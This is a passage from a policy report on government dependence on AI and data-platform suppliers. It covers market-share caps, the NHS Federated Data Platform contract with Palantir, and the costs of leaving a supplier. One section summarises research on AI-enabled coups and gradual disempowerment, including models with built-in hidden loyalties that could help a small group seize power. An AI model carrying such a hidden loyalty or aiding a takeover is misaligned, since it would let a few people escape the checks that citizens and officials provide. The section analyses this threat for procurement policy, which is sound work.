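A cap is harder to design. Suppose ten offices all use a model that has a 5% chance of failing in a given year. On average, 0.5 offices a year would lose their model, and there is a 5% chance that all ten would lose it together. Now suppose a cap forces five of them to switch to another model and, for simplicity, that the extra work of running two models raises each model's chance of failure to 8%.

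| | One model | Two models that fail independently | Two models with half their failures in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average office-failures a year | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Chance of losing all ten offices | 5% | 0.64% | 4% |

The cap is probably worthwhile in the middle column, where the government accepts more small failures in exchange for a much lower risk of a total failure. In the last column, the government has 60% more disruption and almost the same risk of total failure. A regulator should therefore find out how the models fail before capping their shares.

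In the 2010s British ministers tried to reduce the government's reliance on its largest suppliers by introducing a presumption against IT contracts worth more than £100m. Departments hired more companies but moved their work onto the same few clouds. Think Digital Partners' *A decade after breaking up big IT* (2025) quotes the verdict that "Integrator lock-in became platform lock-in". The government also lacked the engineers and commercial staff to manage so many suppliers. In terms of the index, the policy lowered concentration among integrators but let it rise among cloud providers.

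Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* records that the Technology Code of Practice already instructs British departments to use open source and open standards to avoid lock-in. Concentration in the cloud grew anyway, so repeating the instruction is unlikely to achieve much. A more useful rule would withhold spending approval until the supplier had exported a working application and somebody else had run it.

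A publicly owned system removes the risk that a company will withdraw it or raise the price. The British government can run a large service itself. By October 2025, more than 13 million people had proved their identity through its One Login, according to Parallel Parliament (2026). But the committee listed the government's earlier identity scheme, Verify, among projects that had overspent or underdelivered. A fault in One Login would also affect every service that uses it. Can We Still Govern?'s *From Customer to Hostage* describes an American Air Force logistics system that cost $1bn before it was cancelled in 2012. Investigators blamed buyers who knew too little about what they were buying, and a government without that expertise would struggle even more to build a system itself.

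Financial regulators have gone further than most in supervising shared suppliers. Since January 2025 British regulators have been able to set resilience rules for technology companies that the Treasury designates as critical to finance. In November 2025 EU regulators named 19 companies critical to European finance, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft. A government could impose similar duties on the suppliers of its own planning systems. MPs have proposed a milder step. Their amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require a strategy that assesses the risks of overseas technology in critical infrastructure, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs call for UK government to back sovereign IT* (2026).

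The European Union is also trying to change whom governments buy from. The European Commission planned two measures for 2026, a Cloud and AI Development Act to expand European computing capacity and a revision of procurement law that could favour European suppliers in strategic sectors. In October 2025 it introduced a framework for its own purchasing that scores cloud bids on eight aspects of sovereignty, including exposure to foreign law and the openness of the technology. The EU's Data Act will also prohibit cloud companies from charging customers to leave, starting in January 2027. This will help only modestly, because such charges are usually a small part of the cost of switching.

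A preference for European suppliers could raise concentration. If a government replaced three American clouds with shares of 40%, 40% and 20% by two European ones with 70% and 30%, the index would rise from 0.36 to 0.58. The government would be less exposed to foreign orders but more exposed to a fault at its largest supplier. Scoring each bid, as the Commission does, lets a buyer weigh the two risks for each system. The Straits Times reported that Onwurah told Bloomberg Britain was unlikely to build a national competitor alone and should work with France and Germany.

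Several of these remedies could also deprive a government of a combined view across its offices. When each office has its own software, planners have to combine incompatible files, as the US Navy found when it needed several months to list its submarine investments. Mahandru, in *We talked to 12 permanent secretaries about how to rewire the state*, reports that some of Britain's most senior civil servants feared "1,000 flowers blooming", meaning scattered AI pilots with duplicated costs. AWS helped to produce the study he draws on and would gain from larger shared systems, but the civil servants' concern is reasonable. Offices can keep much of the combined view if they share data definitions and a format but use different models to analyse the data. Somebody has to maintain the format, and the combined view will be less detailed and take longer to produce than on a single platform.

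### Arguments about concentrated power

Two works from 2025 describe risks beyond outages and prices. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a small group seize power. Anyone trying to take over a state has always needed the help of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI that did their work would remove this check, particularly if it obeyed one leader, had a hidden loyalty built in, or was available only to a few people. Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower process in *Gradual Disempowerment*. States serve their citizens partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI took over that work, governments could stop responding to people's wishes without anyone planning it.

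Three of their premises bear on procurement:

1. Software can replace the officials who might have refused an order.
2. Whoever controls one widely used model can influence many institutions at once.
3. Sensible individual purchases can add up to a dependence that nobody can easily reverse.

The cases give the first premise limited support. Maven and Claude reportedly produced about 1,000 prioritised targets in a day, which presumably took fewer analysts than it once would have, but commanders still had to approve strikes. Anthropic's refusal to drop two prohibitions was a new kind of check, but a weak one, because the Pentagon found another supplier within hours. Davidson and his co-authors want government contracts to forbid help with a coup. A clause that allows "any lawful use" would formally forbid it, because a coup is illegal. But if the buyer alone decides what is lawful and the model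 is not allowed to refuse, the staff are the only remaining check.

On the second premise, the ten-contract example shows how far one model could reach, but none of the cases contains evidence of a hidden loyalty. Judge Lin found no sign that Anthropic would sabotage its model. Using several suppliers protects better against hidden loyalties than against ordinary errors. Models from different companies often make the same mistakes because they were trained on similar data, but someone trying to plant the same loyalty in three models would usually have to corrupt three companies.

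The third premise has the most support. Britain's defence ministry gave the cost of leaving Palantir as a reason to stay, and its grid operator reportedly felt unable even to hold a competition. But both bodies depend on a company run by people, under contracts that ministers can end at a price. Neither case shows a government that has stopped needing its citizens, who still vote, pay taxes and staff the ministries. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which AI does much more of that work. Their argument can't be tested on today's planning contracts, but a ministry could watch for early signs by counting the strategic choices its staff can still make without the software.

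Defenders of shared platforms can argue that fragmented systems also hide decisions from elected leaders, and have done so for much longer. The British government can't say how much it spends on digital technology, let alone what value each department's model assigns to a day of shortage. The faulty model in the 2012 rail franchise belonged to the department itself, yet ministers didn't learn of the error until Virgin sued. If 20 offices keep their settings in 20 private spreadsheets, junior officials may be making policy in all of them. On a shared platform, a minister could compare the settings on one screen and ask why two offices value the same shortage differently.

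This is a good argument for shared records but a weaker one for a shared supplier. The minister can see the settings, the excluded options and the overrides only if the contract requires the platform to display them, and Parliament can see them only if she passes them on. A single platform also lets whoever controls it, including a future minister with worse intentions, change every office's settings at once. A government could instead let all 20 offices keep different models but require them to report their settings and overrides in one format to a central team and the national audit office. It would learn who is making policy where, and no single person could quickly rewrite policy across all the offices.

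## Deciding whether to renew, replace or leave

A government can use a register to see which suppliers it depends on, but officials can seldom change suppliers until a contract comes up for renewal. England's health service reached that point in 2026 with its Federated Data Platform, which runs on Palantir's software. Ministers could have let the contract end in March 2027, but they extended it by two years and promised to look for a replacement. At the time, critics, supporters and statisticians were still arguing over whether the platform works.

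### From a £1 contract to a national platform

Palantir began working on the NHS's Covid-19 data store in March 2020 for £1. That December it won a two-year contract worth £23m. When the two years ran out, NHS England, the body that runs the health service nationally, had still not opened the competition for a permanent platform, so it paid Palantir £11.5m for another six months. That was double the earlier rate, according to Tech Monitor's *NHS agrees £11.5m Palantir contract extension as costs soar*. NHS England argued in its award notice that changing contractor would require two procurements for the same service, which would be "impractical and uneconomic". The extension came to exactly 50% of the original contract's value, the legal ceiling for an extension of this kind, and NHS England noted that it did not exceed that limit. A further contract of about £25m then covered the move to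 the permanent platform.

NHS England awarded the permanent contract in November 2023, this time after a competition. Palantir leads the winning consortium, which includes Accenture and PwC, and IQVIA, a separate company, supplies software to protect patients' privacy. Computer Weekly's *Palantir awarded NHS FDP data contract* put the value at £330m over seven years, beginning with about £25.6m. Tech Monitor's *Palantir awarded huge contract to run NHS's Federated Data Platform* gave £480m, and the MP Martin Wrigley said in a debate that it was close to £500m (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The higher figures probably reflect the maximum NHS England could spend under the tender.

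NHS England committed to only three years, from March 2024. According to its *Contract explainer*, it can extend the contract by two years and then twice by one year, to March 2031. The "break clause" that MPs argued about was the option not to take the first extension.

The platform sits on top of the systems hospitals already have. In a briefing for MPs, *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?*, Powell (2026) gives the example of booking an operation, when staff may have to search several systems to find out what the patient needs and which theatre is free. The platform brings that information together. Each hospital trust has its own copy and remains legally responsible for its data, as does each integrated care board, which plans and pays for local services. NHS England runs a national copy for planning, with names and NHS numbers removed. Most of the benefits NHS England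 publicises come from daily scheduling, so the platform's influence on strategic choices, such as where to add hospital capacity, is harder to judge.

### Who owns the software

In July 2025 the health minister Karin Smyth told MPs that the NHS keeps the intellectual property in everything it funds or develops on the platform, including the data models, while each side keeps its "background" property, which for Palantir means the underlying product, Foundry (Parallel Parliament's *NHS* (2025)). Thirty-three MPs have signed a motion complaining that key components remain under the supplier's control and that a subscription leaves the NHS "without real ownership" (UK Parliament's *Palantir and the NHS (No. 2)* (2026)).

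Smyth and the MPs could both be right. Suppose the NHS's data model defines a bed by its ward, its patient and the date the patient should go home. The NHS owns that definition and can give it to another company. But Foundry runs the program that estimates the date, the rules about who may see it and the screen where a nurse corrects it, so the new company would have to rebuild all three. The NHS would have to pay for that work, though it would save the cost of redesigning the system.

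The NHS also needs people who understand the system. Tom Bartlett led a team of 150 to build it, and a software licence does not include their knowledge. The government announced in 2025 that it would abolish NHS England and move its work into the health department, which makes it harder to keep such a team together. Palantir's staff will still know how the system works. The company's director of delivery was a member of the programme board in November 2025, according to NHS England's *Federated Data Platform Programme Board minutes*. It makes sense for him to attend discussions of delivery, but the board should discuss prices and exit plans without him.

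### How many hospitals use it

By the end of May 2026, 139 trusts and 35 care boards were "live" on the platform, though a trust can be connected without using it for anything. The Week's *Palantir’s controversial NHS contract* cites a *London Review of Books* report in which a health department official said that 52 of those trusts used none of its applications. That leaves 87 trusts, or 63%, using at least one.

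The lower number weakens an argument on each side. The platform can't have done much for patients in 52 of the trusts that NHS England counts as live. Those trusts would therefore lose little if it closed, so replacing it in 2027 might have disrupted fewer hospitals than the official total.

That will change if the government's plans succeed. Ministers expect every trust and care board to join and start using the core products by 2028/29, according to the health minister Zubir Ahmed's answer in Parallel Parliament's *NHS* (2026). That financial year and the extended contract both end in March 2029, so the NHS could spend two years adding users and then have to move them to another system.

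### Whether the platform works

NHS England says the platform's discharge tool cut delayed discharges by 15%. The Health Foundation, a think tank, compared hospitals that used the tool with those that didn't and found "no noticeable improvement", according to a *BMJ* report that *The Week* cites.

Both findings could be accurate. Suppose delayed discharges fall from 100 a day to 85 in hospitals with the tool, and from 100 to 86 in the rest. The first group has improved by 15%, but 14 points of that would probably have happened anyway, so the tool is responsible for about one. The Health Foundation's comparison is therefore better evidence of the tool's effect than a before-and-after figure. It isn't conclusive, since some of the other hospitals may have used rival software, which would hide a real benefit. And if the hospitals that adopted the tool had been going through an unusually bad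 spell, some of their recovery would have happened without it, and a favourable comparison would overstate the tool's effect.

Palantir also claims to be helping deliver 99,000 more operations. The campaign group Foxglove replies that nearly a third of trusts using the theatre-scheduling tool did fewer operations after they got it. That is weaker evidence against the tool than it sounds, because about half the trusts would have done fewer by chance if the tool had no effect and nothing else changed. But other things did change, including NHS-wide efforts to reduce waiting lists, so the 99,000 figure doesn't show what the software contributed either.

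The early pilots have the same weakness. North Tees and Hartlepool reported 36% fewer patients staying 21 days or longer, and trusts in Dorset said they had made room for 2,500 more surgical treatments a year. But NHS England published these results without showing what similar trusts achieved over the same period.

In July 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics, found that NHS England did not have enough evidence to say that the platform was directly responsible for improvements. The platform may still help. The National Audit Office, which audits public spending, is reviewing the rollout and its costs and expects to report this winter. Imperial College London is evaluating the effects on patients, but its final report is due in 2029, after the NHS will have written the specification for the replacement. Interim results in 2027 would therefore be much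 more useful.

The disputed benefits also affect whether continuing is worth the cost. The government's infrastructure authority has raised its estimate of the programme's lifetime cost to £1.1bn, against benefits of £808m, according to TechRadar's *Will replacing Palantir solve the NHS’s fragmented governance problem?*. On those figures, the NHS gets back 73p for each pound over the whole programme. But ministers can't recover the money already spent, so they should weigh only the remaining costs and benefits. Suppose that £400m of the cost and £100m of the benefits are in the past. Continuing would then cost £700m and bring in £708m, so it would be just worthwhile. If the evaluators found that the platform caused only half of the remaining benefits, continuing would bring in only £354m, and ministers should stop.

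Stopping the programme is also different from changing its supplier. The contract with Palantir accounts for at most £330m of the £1.1bn, assuming the two figures cover the same period. The rest presumably pays for staff, local installation and other suppliers, and much of that spending would continue under a new supplier.

### The case for keeping it

NHS England and Palantir say that the company won a proper competition, that the contract includes safeguards against lock-in and that the platform is improving services. Palantir's Louis Mosley also said that using the break clause would "harm patient care" (Digital Health's *Government considers use of break clause in Palantir NHS contract* (2026)).

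Bartlett has made the most detailed public case. Many MPs who want to drop the platform point to Greater Manchester, whose care board has refused to adopt it and uses its own system. Matt Hennessy, the board's most senior data official, gave evidence to the Health and Social Care Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2026). The science committee also argued that companies other than Palantir could supply this kind of "middleware", UK Parliament reported.

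Bartlett calls the comparison a false equivalence in *MPs heard Manchester is better than FDP. It seems they were misled*. He classes Greater Manchester's system as one of the regional platforms that care boards use for analysis, and argues that it can't match what the national platform does. His five-part series, which ends with *Inside FDP*, attributes the difference to the way the platform represents "object types and actions". For example, staff can look up a bed on the platform, assign it to a patient and have the change appear for everyone else, whereas a report would only list the bed. He concedes that some objections to the platform and its supplier have merit.

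Bartlett helped to create the platform and has a reputation to protect, but he also knows it better than most of its critics. The NHS could easily test his claim by giving both systems the same 20 tasks, such as finding a free theatre, rebooking a cancelled operation and arranging a discharge, and recording which ones staff can complete. If Greater Manchester's system failed most of the tasks, a replacement modelled on it would leave some hospitals worse off, though it would barely affect the 52 trusts that use no applications.

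An executive at the software company Optro argues in TechRadar that a new supplier would inherit the same old hospital systems and divided responsibility for data. Three-quarters of NHS providers already say their outdated technology needs investment. This is a reason not to expect too much from a British replacement, though it doesn't explain why the NHS should stay with Palantir.

### The decision of November 2026

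Two parliamentary committees had asked ministers to use the break clause. In July the health committee cited the availability of other systems, worries about data security and doubts about the platform's effectiveness. It also warned that "serious mistrust" of Palantir could deter patients from sharing their data (Health Tech World's *MPs urge health minister to drop Palantir data platform* (2026)).

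On 16 November James Frith, the minister for health innovation, told the Commons that Palantir would stay until March 2029. Stan (2026), in *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now*, reports that he called the extension "a bridge, not the destination". The government will begin buying a replacement in the second half of 2027 and expects this to take 18 months. The tender will emphasise open standards. Frith wants more room for British technology. Foreign companies may bid, but he did not say whether Palantir may. According to *Perché la sanità britannica chiuderà il contratto con Palantir* (2026), by the Italian news agency AGI, he gave choice, resilience and long-term value for money as his reasons, and said that the politics of Palantir's managers and its other customers had played no part.

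If the tender opens on the first possible day, in July 2027, the NHS will choose a supplier in January 2029, less than three months before the contract ends. If it opens in December, the NHS will choose in June 2029, after the contract has ended. Neither date leaves enough time to move 174 organisations, and there will probably be more by then. Unless much of the work starts before the award, ministers will have to pay Palantir for further help or take one of the remaining one-year extensions. *WIN* (2026), an account by the campaign group Good Law Project, says the transition begins in January 2027, which would help if it means exporting data and rebuilding applications.

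Ministers could also have kept the service running by using the exit support in Palantir's contract. The *Financial Times* reported that an official review concluded it was impractical to replace Palantir within four months. Hegarty (2026), writing for Foxglove in *Three questions for ministers to answer about Palantir's NHS contract*, replied that such a quick replacement was unnecessary because the contract obliges Palantir to provide up to 24 months of "termination assistance". The full 24 months, starting in March 2027, would also have ended in March 2029.

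Both routes could therefore have kept Palantir in place until the same month. Under the first, Palantir would have spent two years helping the NHS to leave, whereas the extension also lets it use that time to gain users. Palantir seems to see the opportunity. Hegarty (2026), in *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029*, says the company's chief lobbyist emailed MPs that morning about how it would use the time to improve its position for future contracts. One possible advantage of the extension is that the NHS would still have up to 24 months of help available after 2029, if the duty to assist also applies when a contract expires normally. Which route was better depends partly on what Palantir could charge for the assistance and whether hospitals could have added new tools during it, and neither is clear from the public debate.

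### How each renewal can lead to the next

A buyer can make a defensible decision at every renewal and still pay far too much in the end. Suppose a health ministry would have to spend £75m once to leave its supplier, and would then save £15m a year. If *T* is the number of years over which officials count the savings, the result in millions of pounds is

gain from leaving = 15*T* − 75

| Years of savings counted | Gain or loss from leaving |
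|---|---|
| 2 | −£45m |
| 5 | £0 |
| 7 | +£30m |
| 10 | +£75m |

The supplier offers a two-year extension. An official compares the £75m cost of leaving with the £30m that leaving would save over those two years, finds a net loss of £45m, and recommends staying. Two years later her successor does the same calculation and gets the same answer. After five extensions the ministry has given up £150m of savings to avoid spending £75m.

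The savings would last as long as the ministry needs the service and the new system works, so *T* should be that whole period. Counting only the length of the extension is a mistake. If *T* is ten years, leaving is £75m better than staying. If the new system would need replacing after four years, leaving loses £15m and the official who stays is right.

Short extensions also let the supplier charge more. If officials compare costs over only two years, the supplier can charge up to £37.5m a year more than a rival before leaving looks worthwhile. If they compare costs over ten years, the limit falls to £7.5m a year.

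Other assumptions change how long the ministry needs to recover its £75m.

| Assumption | Years to recover the cost |
|---|---|
| As above | 5 |
| Savings discounted at 3.5% a year | 5.6 |
| Leaving costs £95m, because more hospitals have joined | 6.3 |
| Leaving costs £40m, because the ministry has prepared | 2.7 |
| Saving of £25m a year | 3 |
| Saving of £5m a year | 15 |

The annual saving matters most and is the hardest to predict. A rival that promises to save £15m may deliver £5m, or its system may be worse for patients. A trial rebuild of one application, like the one suggested for the Ministry of Defence, would narrow the range of likely savings.

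An extension can still make sense, but waiting two years costs the ministry £30m in lost savings, so it pays only if leaving becomes more than £30m cheaper in that time. If staff use the two years to clean the data, copy the custom code and rebuild the most important applications, the cost of leaving might fall from £75m to £40m. The ministry would then be £5m better off for waiting, provided the preparations cost nothing extra. If instead more hospitals join and nobody prepares, the cost of leaving rises to £95m and the delay makes the ministry £50m worse off. Frith's bridge will be worth its cost if the NHS can show by 2029 that leaving has become much cheaper. Officials could start by publishing an estimate of the cost of leaving now and updating it every six months.

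### Buyers that have left

Some governments do leave a supplier. In 2022 Palantir gave Britain's housing ministry a free system for Homes for Ukraine, the scheme that placed refugees with British hosts. The ministry and local councils used it to track visa applications, hosts and safety checks. After six months the ministry began to pay, reportedly £4.5m for the first year and £5.5m for the second. It has since replaced the system and says it saved millions, according to *One end date is not an exit*, europeanpowell's critical survey of Palantir's British contracts.

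If the saving is annual, it can hardly be more than the £5.5m that the ministry was paying, and "millions" suggests at least £2m. The net saving could be smaller, because it is unclear what the replacement cost to build and run or whether the ministry subtracted this. The exit shows that using a system that is free at first needn't lead to permanent dependence. But the NHS would find it much harder to leave, because a hospital platform connects to hundreds of local systems and has to work every night. The ministry's exit was easier because one ministry controlled the system, the scheme had one main purpose and the number of new arrivals had fallen since 2022.

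europeanpowell also lists five East Midlands police forces that ended a trial of Palantir's software and a border tool that the Cabinet Office dropped in 2024. These buyers stopped using a product, which is easier than replacing one that staff depend on.

Security agencies find it harder to leave. France's domestic intelligence agency, the DGSI, turned to Palantir after the Paris attacks of November 2015, when it thought no French product was ready. It renewed the contract several times, most recently for three years in December 2025. In the summer of 2026 France announced that the agency would switch to software from the French company ChapsVision, according to AGI. The announcement doesn't show that the new system works or that the old one is off, although The New Arab writes as if the change has already happened. Even if the switch goes well, France will have taken more than ten years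 to replace an emergency purchase, and it had to wait for a domestic company to develop an alternative, which few smaller countries could count on.

### What makes it possible to leave

A buyer needs five things in order to leave, and it can get most of them cheaply only while suppliers are competing for the contract.

| What the buyer needs | When to secure it | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Usable data exports | In the tender | Another company loads the export and reproduces last month's reports |
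| Rights in data models and custom code | Before signing | The buyer keeps a current copy outside the platform |
| Help with the transition | Before signing, with a length and a price | The supplier helps to move one small application |
| A tested exit plan | A draft before signing, then a test every year | Somebody outside the project times the test and records what broke |
| Staff who understand the system | Before the system goes live | They can change a rule without calling the supplier |

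A supplier can easily promise to export raw records, but these may be of little use on their own. If a hospital receives ten million rows without the definitions that connect a patient to a bed, the new supplier has to work out the connections again. The contract should require the outgoing supplier to export the definitions, the history of changes and the access rules as well. For a planning model, the export should also include the objective function, the constraints and every weight, since the replacement will otherwise start with the new supplier's defaults.

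Custom code that a buyer owns may also be less useful than expected if it runs only on the old platform. The ministry could require developers to write calculations in a common programming language and use the supplier's own tools only for screens and menus. This would be less convenient for the developers and make the first version slower to build, but a later supplier could reuse the calculations and would have to rebuild only the screens and menus.

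The NHS secured some of this in 2023. Its contract gives it rights in the data models and, according to Foxglove, two years of help. When the first chance to leave approached, the *Financial Times* reported that officials thought a replacement within four months was impractical. They were probably right about the four months, but the contract terms were no substitute for earlier preparation. The NHS had known since 2023 that this date was coming, and could have paid another company to rebuild an application or two by then.

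American civilian agencies have a written policy on these terms. Memorandum M-25-22, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, tells them to protect themselves against lock-in when they buy AI. Their contracts should cover knowledge transfer from the supplier, data and model portability, and clear pricing. Agencies must also settle who owns what, and suppliers may not train commercial models on an agency's non-public data without its consent. The policy applies to tenders issued from about the start of October 2025, and to contract extension options that agencies exercise after that date. An American agency in the NHS's position would therefore have had to consider these terms again when it extended its contract.

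M-25-22 covers the first three rows of the table fairly well, but it doesn't require agencies to test an exit or keep staff who could carry one out. It is also an executive instruction, so a later administration can withdraw it. M-25-22 itself replaced a memorandum that President Biden's officials had issued months earlier. It exempts national security systems, so it would not cover a tool such as Maven or Thunderforge.

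Defence has older rules, written mainly for weapons. A federal statute (section 4401 of title 10) requires major defence programmes to use a modular design with open interfaces as far as practicable, so that the Pentagon can replace one part without replacing the rest. Like the testing laws for major weapons, it would seldom cover planning software. In December 2024 Senators Elizabeth Warren and Eric Schmitt introduced a bill aimed more directly at AI and cloud contracts. The bill would require the Pentagon to hold competitions, keep control of government data and give priority to systems that work with those of other suppliers. It is unclear whether Congress has since enacted any of it.

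The documented interfaces that Hegseth's memo requires let a rival read the data, but they don't give the Pentagon rights in the custom code or any help with moving to another supplier. A defence ministry buying a depot model would have to negotiate those terms itself. An other transaction agreement allows this if the ministry asks before the prototype begins.
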